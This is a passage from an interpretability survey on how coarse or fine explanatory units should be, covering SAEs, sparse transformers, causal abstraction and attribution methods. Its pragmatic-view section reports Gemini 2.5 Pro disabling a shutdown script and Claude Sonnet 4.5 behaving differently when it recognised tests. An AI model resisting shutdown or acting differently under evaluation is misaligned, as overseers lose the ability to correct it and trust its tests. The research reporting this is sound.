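The diagrams that people read are therefore quite coarse. Defenders can fairly reply that a supernode is a better coarse unit than a layer, since its members share a role on the prompt and a sceptical reader can inspect them. But two analysts may group the same features differently, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were. They also usually perturbed whole supernodes, so the causal evidence for attribution graphs is mostly about the groups and less about the individual features inside them.

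### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained models to be easier to interpret. During training on Python code, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons. On 20 simple tasks, the models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

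One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a node can be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

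A second circuit bears on Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that short explanations leave out edge cases. To tell how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Here a short, fine-grained explanation led the researchers to an edge case, and it is hard to see how a claim about whole layers could have done so.

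These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think the models are unlikely ever to match the best systems. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra compute by working on existing models. It approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When applied to single MLP matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, the method produced circuits that typically needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to do equally well. However, a matrix can be factorised in many ways, and another procedure might find different units.

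Other follow-ups suggest that much work remains. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single weights, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and checked the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This is a large improvement, but most of the weights remain unexplained even in models built to be interpretable. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter model to predict steps in simple proofs. The circuits of the dense version and of a version with 75% of its weights at zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. A circuit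 from a sparse model may therefore be a poor guide to how a dense model does the same task.

### Instability as a fault of the tools

Defenders of fine units usually attribute unstable results to immature tools, and expect better tools to converge on the same units. This assumes that a network has a definite set of features to find, which has to be argued separately. But where researchers know the right answer, they can at least check whether a tool finds it.

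The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues built allows such a check, because they know exactly which vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. They gave an SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned feature was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions would score roughly 0.24. A transcoder with the same settings did considerably better, reaching 0.709. The SAE, a standard tool, therefore recovered the fine units badly even though this model contained them.

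Some instability may come from the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to copies trained from other seeds. The SAE reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it did almost as well as on its own model. This helps explain instability across retrained models, but not why two SAEs disagree about the same activations. Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the copies share features.

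The reply must also be testable, or defenders could blame the tools for any unstable result. A natural prediction is that the units should converge as the tools improve. The search for a "during" feature is evidence against this, because larger transcoders gave narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues think that meaningful concepts exist at several levels of abstraction and that future dictionaries will probably need to be hierarchical. If so, even a much better tool would offer units of several sizes, and the analyst would still have to choose among them.

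## The case for choosing the unit by the question

A third view is that the right size of unit depends on the question, whereas defenders of coarse units and defenders of fine ones both assume that one size explains a network best. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Saying that it pecked because the card was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet card too. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation. If the bird had learned to peck only at crimson, the finer explanation would be right.

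### Causal abstraction

If any level is allowed, an analyst needs some way to tell a good account from a "just-so" story that has nothing to do with the model's workings. Causal abstraction provides a test that works at every level:

1. Write down a high-level model, which is a short list of variables and the rules by which they determine one another and the output.
2. Assign each variable its own set of low-level units, with no unit in two sets, and ignore any units left over. Then define a map that translates the activations of each set into a value of its variable.
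3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and store the activations of one set. Run it on the base with the stored activations swapped in.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, by giving the variable the value it has on the source input, and compare the two outputs.
5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

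Step 3 is activation patching, except that the high-level model predicts what each patch will do. The result can therefore disprove the account, rather than only show that a unit matters.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the test on a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and reports whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. They set its weights by hand so that four neurons handled the first pair and four others the second. The network agreed with the high-level model for all 531,441 combinations of a base input and two sources. When they trained a network on the same task instead, its weights did not show how it worked. The high-level model still fitted after they rotated the hidden layer into new coordinates, so the matching units were directions in that layer rather than individual neurons.

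### Adding three numbers

Two different high-level models can pass the test on the same network. For example, a network can add three numbers, a, b and c, by copying them into hidden units h1, h2 and h3, which the output unit then sums. One analyst proposes that the network adds a and b first, then c, while another proposes that it adds b and c first, then a. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7).

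| High-level model | Units swapped | Model's prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a and b first; h1 and h2 together hold the sum | h1, h2 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Adds b and c first; h2 and h3 together hold the sum | h2, h3 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 |
| Adds a and b first; h1 alone holds the sum | h1 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |

The first two models make correct predictions for every choice of numbers, so both score a perfect 1. Yet no hidden unit holds a partial sum, and the network adds in neither order. The test can reject some models, since the third one fails. But passing it shows only that the network responds to certain swaps as if it had computed a + b, not that it adds a and b first.

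The question an analyst wants to answer determines how fine the units should be. To predict what happens when the first two numbers are corrupted together, the first model is enough. A model with one variable for each hidden unit also passes. It implies the first two models and predicts the effect of swapping h1 alone, which they cannot. This is a good argument for finer units, but it applies again at each finer level, until the account is the full list of weights and activations. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers already have that list for every network, and it does not help them understand anything. An analyst therefore has to stop at a coarser level.

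Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on the level too. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compared these using the same similarity score they used to compare GPT-2 with Pythia. Pairs within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while pairs from different groups averaged 0.01. The sorting networks are alike if the question is whether a network sorts or counts, but not if it is how the network sorts. Sun and Toneva also warn that a network must agree with a proposed algorithm to implement it, but that agreement alone is not enough, as the addition example shows.

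### Learned features from dictionaries of different sizes

The strongest alternative to this view is the hope that SAEs will eventually find the network's own units, so that the analyst no longer has to choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and checked some of the results on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

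Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a technique they call stitching. They added features one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. How closely a feature's direction matched its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE largely predicted the result. In GPT-2 small, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they classified these as novel. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

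Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The full gap in error between the two SAEs is 18%, so missing features account for roughly half of it. When two SAEs were the same size, 94% of features had a close counterpart, so training a second SAE does not by itself explain the differences.

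The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the errors show no clear size at which a larger one would be complete. The error falls from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and each doubling reduces it by less than the one before.

Larger dictionaries have their own problem, because they may combine separate concepts into one feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. SAE training rewards having few active features, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square". As this account predicts, some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one.

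Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their larger dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature from five candidates. The language model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, and replacing them with their nearest matches from an SAE of similar size made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

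Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes describe a model at different granularities and that none of them supplies canonical units. The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so its decomposition leaves out nearly half of what distinguishes the features. A direction can also be a sum of others without the model using it that way. GPT-2 small might place "Einstein" near "scientist" and "Germany" because the concepts are related, but still treat Einstein as a single concept in later layers. Leask and colleagues did not test very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. On eight classification datasets, the best size for identifying a property with a single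 feature varied by dataset.

### The pragmatic view

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, turned this sort of advice into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gives up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and proposes to measure progress on proxy tasks, which have an objective result today and stand in for something researchers will need to do with future models. By this standard, the right unit is whichever one gets the task done. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and moving to complicated ones only when these fail.

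Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at distinguishing tests from real use. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Steering has side effects that may have contributed to the 8%, and Google DeepMind names ruling these out as a core difficulty of such work.

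In another case the best unit was the whole model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This result is consistent with confusion, but a model that resisted shutdown only when its instructions left room for it would also have complied.

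The team still found fine units useful for some tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that SAEs helped analysts find possible causes that nobody had thought of, but did worse than steering vectors and probes when the analyst already had a concept in mind. This fits the original argument for learned features. Google DeepMind also excludes GPT-2 small from its recommended settings, because findings about such a small model may be quirks that do not carry over to larger ones. That policy weakens any evidence about stability that comes from GPT-2 small.

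The pragmatic view gained ground in 2026. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by whether they support concrete decisions outside interpretability research. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety measures soon. They recommend the ambitious programme of complete understanding to anyone who wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They rate this programme as harder to scale but more robust to a deceptive model, though they have not measured either property.

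Task results have also been more mixed than the Sonnet example suggests. Guan and colleagues tried a fixed steering vector against a jailbreak, and it had almost no effect. A pragmatist therefore has to test in each case whether a simple direction works.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) think that researchers can do better than judging case by case. If changing a direction makes a model refuse more often on the tested prompts, that shows an effect on those prompts, but not that the direction is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold under a new kind of jailbreak. They want every claim to specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions that support it, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot separate. In the addition example, the two orders of adding would be such rivals.

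*Would this change your answer?* (2026) defends proxies by arguing that there is often no alternative. Developers use interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. Researchers can at least try the tools on unusual behaviours with known causes, and a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed on harder cases. The paper's main caveat is that a proxy covers only causes that researchers can check by changing the prompt, which may not be the causes that matter in practice.

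### Choosing the level that flatters the result

An analyst who may use any level can try several and report the one that worked. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing at each level, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 levels. The analyst can also make the explanation so coarse that it cannot fail. A high-level model with no variables between input and output passes whenever the network gives the right answers, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them.

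The pragmatic programme can have this problem too. Google DeepMind allows researchers to explore freely and then choose a proxy task that fits what they found. The team warns that a proxy can mislead, citing a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail. But even strong results on a task chosen to fit a finding are weak evidence for that finding.

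The usual reply is that the analyst can fix the level of explanation before the analysis. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses a request could first specify the variable ("the topic is harmful"), the layer and direction expected to represent it, the swaps to run, and the accuracy required to pass, then collect fresh prompts for the test. The analyst can still explore beforehand, as long as the test does not reuse the exploratory prompts.

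Committing to a claim in advance prevents analysts from selecting one to fit the results, but they can still choose a claim that almost any network would satisfy. The plan should therefore also name a rival explanation that the test could favour, such as "the prompt contains certain keywords", and include prompts on which the two explanations disagree. Choosing the unit by the question also changes what counts as instability. Two analysts who use different dictionary sizes because they have different questions do not contradict each other. If they use the same question, units and swaps and still get different answers, at least one of their explanations is unreliable.

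## Attributions to single inputs and to groups of inputs

Attributions to inputs are a good test of whether larger units are more stable, because part of the answer has been proved mathematically. An input here is a single variable, such as a loan applicant's income, a pixel, or a word. Analysts can make the explanation coarser by scoring groups of inputs instead.

### Shapley values

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its average output. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

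φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the expected output when the analyst knows only the inputs in S.

Suppose a credit model uses income and debt, and its average score is 10. For one applicant, the expected score is 16 given income alone, 14 given debt alone, and 18 given both. Income adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Debt adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values sum to 8, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. To rank inputs for the model as a whole, analysts usually average each input's absolute Shapley values over many applicants.

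### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either without losing accuracy. After one training run, inputs A and B might score (0.6, 0.1), and after another run, (0.1, 0.6). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then have three desirable properties at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the higher-scoring input first. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. The proof is short:

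1. Suppose that a ranking has all three properties.
2. Because it is complete, it puts either A or B first. Say it puts A first.
3. Because it is stable, it also puts A first for the model in which B scores higher.
4. To be faithful to that model it must put B first, which is a contradiction.

The proof requires only a pair of inputs whose order can reverse when the model is retrained, and does not use Shapley values or correlation. Its practical importance therefore depends on how often such reversals happen. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They think the true share is probably higher, because the survey had only 32% statistical power at its 10% threshold.

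In a dataset of 30 measurements from breast tumours, two retrained tree-based models disagreed more than 10% of the time about which input scored higher for 37% of pairs of inputs. Part of this came from testing each model on different patients, and with a fixed test set the share fell to 23%. For small neural networks, the share was 87%. Little of that came from noise in estimating the scores, since recomputing them for a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

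Correlated inputs can still have a stable ranking. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important. It is less clear how large the difference in importance must be for a ranking to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's simulations gave no reversals when the true effects were 1.1 and 0.9, while another gave 48% for the same difference.

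A faithful ranking should change if a retrained model relies on different inputs, so the theorem is also less of a problem for attribution methods than it may seem. However, it does rule out using one model's ranking to describe every model trained the same way.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, usually at least 25, and averaging each input's score across them. In the example above, 25 models might split 13 to 12, which gives averages of 0.36 and 0.34. The averages can't be equal with an odd number of models, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the gap between the averages by its standard error and declare a tie if the ratio is below 1.96. Here the gap is 0.02 and the standard error is about 0.1, so the ratio is about 0.2 and the analyst reports a tie.

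If one input really is more important, averaging eventually shows it. For at most a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, the number of models must be at least

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. For the two measurements of tumour size, this comes to about 120 models. The observed rate of reversals fell from 44.8% with one model to 29.8% with 25 and to zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models for this test and every average of 50 would use the same ones.

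An option that requires less computation is to use one model and leave a pair unranked when the confidence intervals of its scores overlap. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the reversal rate was 3.1% with this method, 3.7% with averaging 25 models, and 18.7% with an ordinary single-model ranking. But this method ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs, while the other two methods ranked all of them.

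Reporting two interchangeable inputs as tied discards one bit of information about their order, and reporting five as tied discards 6.9 bits. Caraker and colleagues argue that this information was unreliable because the order would change with retraining. The order is unreliable as a description of the training procedure, but a bank uses one particular model, and which input that model relies on is a fact about that model. Caraker and colleagues accept this for debugging, where they recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning about instability.

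### What a group's total hides

The analyst can also score the two inputs as a group. If (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6) are equally likely, each input has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Their covariance is the average product minus the product of the means, or 0.06 − 0.1225 = −0.0625. The variance of the sum is therefore

Var(A + B) = 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 2 × (−0.0625) = 0

The group scores 0.7 every time, so the explanation is perfectly stable. It is also faithful as a claim about the group. But suppose A is income and B is a postcode that correlates with race. One model relies mainly on income and the other mainly on the postcode, and an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which model the bank is using. The auditor cannot learn this from the group score, because it is the same for both models. Reporting a tie has the same drawback.

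Grouping works so well here because the errors are exactly opposite. It helps less if they are independent, and not at all if they move together:

| How the two scores vary | Possible scores | Covariance | Standard deviation of the sum | As a share of its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | (0.6, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.6) | −0.0625 | 0 | 0% |
| Independently | All four combinations | 0 | 0.35 | 51% |
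| Together | (0.6, 0.6) or (0.1, 0.1) | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 71% |

The standard deviation for a single input is also 71% of the mean, so grouping inputs whose scores move together does not reduce the relative variation. If the errors are independent, the total has a larger standard deviation than either score, but a smaller one relative to its mean.

Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, but Caraker and colleagues show that this guarantees opposite errors only within one model and for one prediction. If a group of m inputs has a fixed total and each score has variance σ², the covariance between any two is −σ²/(m − 1), which gives −0.0625 for the pair above. Retrained models make different predictions and rely on the group to different degrees, so the group's total can change too. The paper's suggested wording for disclosures nevertheless describes the group's total importance as stable.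 An analyst should measure how much the total varies across retrained models before using that wording.

### Pixels and regions

A single pixel rarely means much, so researchers have long scored regions of images instead. LIME (2016) divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, then hides random sets of them and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. XRAI (2019) combines pixel scores within segments of the image. XRAI's record on stability is mixed. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), Elangovan and Ting describe an earlier study of chest X-rays in which XRAI was the most repeatable method on one network but performed differently on another.

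OSCAR, a recent method, uses regions to detect shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs of faces. In all but 50 of the photographs, the blond people were women and the others were men. They trained a second network on more balanced data and a third to predict gender. They divided each network's attribution maps into blocks, ranked the blocks by average score in each image, and took each block's median rank over the test set. If the first network's ranking resembles the gender network's by more than the balanced network's ranking explains, the first network is probably using gender as a shortcut.

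For the ResNet50 architecture, this partial correlation was 0.96 with blocks of both 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels. On chest X-rays it was 0.90 and 0.91, respectively. The correlations were also consistent when the researchers retrained all three networks with new seeds. Achara and colleagues conclude that blocks are better than pixels because averaging smooths out noise. They cite the consistent block-level results as support but do not compare them with results from a pixel-level version of the method. The method also ranks the blocks, combines many images and reduces the results to one correlation, and any of these steps could produce the stability.

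The agreement between block sizes is weak evidence too. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their influence on the output and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In ResNet50 that layer has only 7 by 7 positions for images of this size, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. Both block sizes are finer than that, so their results were unlikely to differ much.

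Achara and colleagues found better evidence that the maps are informative. They used the maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the positions of the maps' values, accuracy was only 21.1%. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut seemed to be spread across the image, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet50 and fell slightly with another network. They recommend reporting both coarse blocks, which suit diffuse cues, and fine blocks, which suit local ones.

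*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews and argues that the choice of unit to perturb matters more than how the method computes its scores. In one test, the researchers blurred the areas each attribution map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's score fell, compared with a random map. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with the area an AI tool had been told to edit.

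| Map | Deletion test, edited photos | Deletion test, fully generated photos | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one square patch at a time | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Blur one superpixel at a time | 0.135 | 0.037 | 0.424 |
| A fixed blob in the centre | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |

Superpixels matched the edited area much better than square patches but did somewhat worse on deletion. On fully generated photos, their advantage over a random map could be due to chance. Superpixels took 5 seconds per map, compared with 45 for square patches. The fixed blob had the highest overlap of the three even though its map does not depend on the detector, so good overlap with the edit is poor evidence of faithfulness.

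The results do not clearly support the claim that the unit matters more. Switching from square patches to superpixels changed the deletion result by 0.041 and the overlap by 0.168. Another of the paper's region methods, which searches for a small region whose removal changes the score, differed from the one-superpixel-at-a-time method by similar amounts, 0.053 and 0.152. Kuturin and colleagues also warn that on an earlier version of the detector, replacing deleted areas with an average colour instead of a blur turned the region methods' advantage into a disadvantage. These experiments test faithfulness and overlap, so they do not show whether superpixel maps are more stable.

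### Words and phrases

Attribution methods for text usually score either single tokens or spans of several tokens. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a review containing "not bad", and its output is 0 without either word, −0.2 with only "not", −0.8 with only "bad", and 0.4 with both. The Shapley value of "not" is 0.5 and that of "bad" is −0.1. As a single span, "not bad" scores 0.4. The span is probably the more useful unit for a reader, since the phrase is mildly positive, but its score doesn't show that "not" reversed the effect of "bad".

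Scoring a span can give a different answer from adding up the scores of its tokens. If an effect appears only when three tokens are all present, each receives a third of it, so the scores of any two add up to two thirds. If the analyst merges those two into a span before computing the scores, the effect is divided between two inputs instead of three, and the span receives half. Researchers who report span scores therefore need to state which method they used.

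Spans are easier than single tokens to compare across paraphrases of a prompt. If "not bad" becomes "pretty good", no token in the new version corresponds to "not", but an analyst can still compare the two phrases. However, two analysts may choose different boundaries for the spans. This argument for spans is based on how the scores work and does not show that spans make explanations more stable.

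### Stable maps that ignore the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised, even though this destroys what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that failed this check, in effect traced the edges of objects in the image. Such maps look smooth and convincing, and would do very well on a test of stability across seeds.

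This check puts a stability result in context. If maps from two seeds correlate at 0.90, but the maps before and after randomisation correlate at 0.85, most of the apparent stability does not come from training. Averaging over large regions can raise both numbers. OSCAR's correlations do respond to a change that should affect them, with the partial correlation falling from strongly positive to negative as Achara and colleagues added more photographs that broke the link between hair colour and gender.

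The choice of method can also change which models appear stable. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They computed the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights each position separately, and Grad-CAM++, which gives each channel a single weight. They measured the overlap between the highlighted areas and the correlation between the full maps.

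| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks swap places between the methods, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. They conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together, and that anyone who claims a model is stable should name the method.

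The correlations in their results make the problem look worse, because with either method, ranking the networks by correlation gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by overlap. One possible reason is that a high overlap could mean only that the highlighted areas were large. Each area included every pixel above 20% of the map's range, which could be much of the image, and two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image overlap by about 0.67 on average.

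The overlap was higher with LayerCAM than with Grad-CAM++ for all three networks, even though LayerCAM uses finer weights. This counts slightly against the idea that coarser methods are more stable. However, fine-tuning changes the model, so some of the change in the maps may accurately reflect changes in the model.

### Explanations for a region of possible inputs

An explanation can also be coarse or fine in how many cases it covers, from one applicant to all applicants. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of possible inputs into regions where different attribution methods agree. Each region is a group of cases, such as all applicants under 30, not a patch of an image.

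Suppose a model's output includes the term 3·X₁·X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One method scores X₁ by revealing it before the other inputs, so the possible values of X₂ cancel and X₁ scores zero. Another method reveals X₁ last, which gives 6 or −6 when X₁ is 2, depending on X₂. The methods disagree over the whole population, but both give 6 if the analyst looks only at cases where X₂ is 1. Here the finer explanation is more stable when the attribution method changes.

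Agreement between methods is not enough to justify ever smaller regions. In a region with only one case, nothing varies, so every method gives every input a score of zero and the analyst learns nothing from their agreement. Herbinger and colleagues therefore look for a few regions that are easy to interpret.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines what someone can learn from an explanation of one case. Suppose an applicant knows only the general type of model a bank uses and its prediction for her. Many models fit that prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows them to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well models in the set can fit random labels. This is stricter than requiring the explanation to rule out a few models, because the remaining ones could be just as varied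 as before.

By this definition, many popular explanations are uninformative unless the applicant knows more about the model. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Suppose that an applicant's score is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to income is 2. If her income rises by 0.1, she might expect a score of 0.7, but a smooth function can bend sharply, so the actual score could be almost anything. If she also knows that the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, the score must be between 0.695 and 0.705.

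The result applies to outsiders who see one explanation. An analyst with access to the weights can learn much more. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations, in their current form, would satisfy the EU AI Act's right to an explanation. One remedy they propose is for the developer to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. Such stability makes the explanation more informative because it rules out models that behave differently nearby.

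## Whether learned features reappear when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed leaves the language model unchanged, so any difference between the two sets of features comes from the autoencoder. Researchers can also directly test how granularity affects reproducibility by training dictionaries of 512 and 131,072 features on the same activations and checking which size is more reproducible.

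### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. Features have no natural order, so they paired features across SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

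By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur reliably while others almost never do.

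Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which passages would activate it. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, against an average of 0.72. Features that recurred in more SAEs had higher-scoring descriptions on average, but an analyst with only one SAE would still miss some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

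### How often each feature comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and looked for each of its features in the other 95:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues count a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Depending on the analysis, 45% to 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training initially reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

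Chance matches cannot explain the stable group, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, far below 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically generated descriptions of those SAEs' features could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

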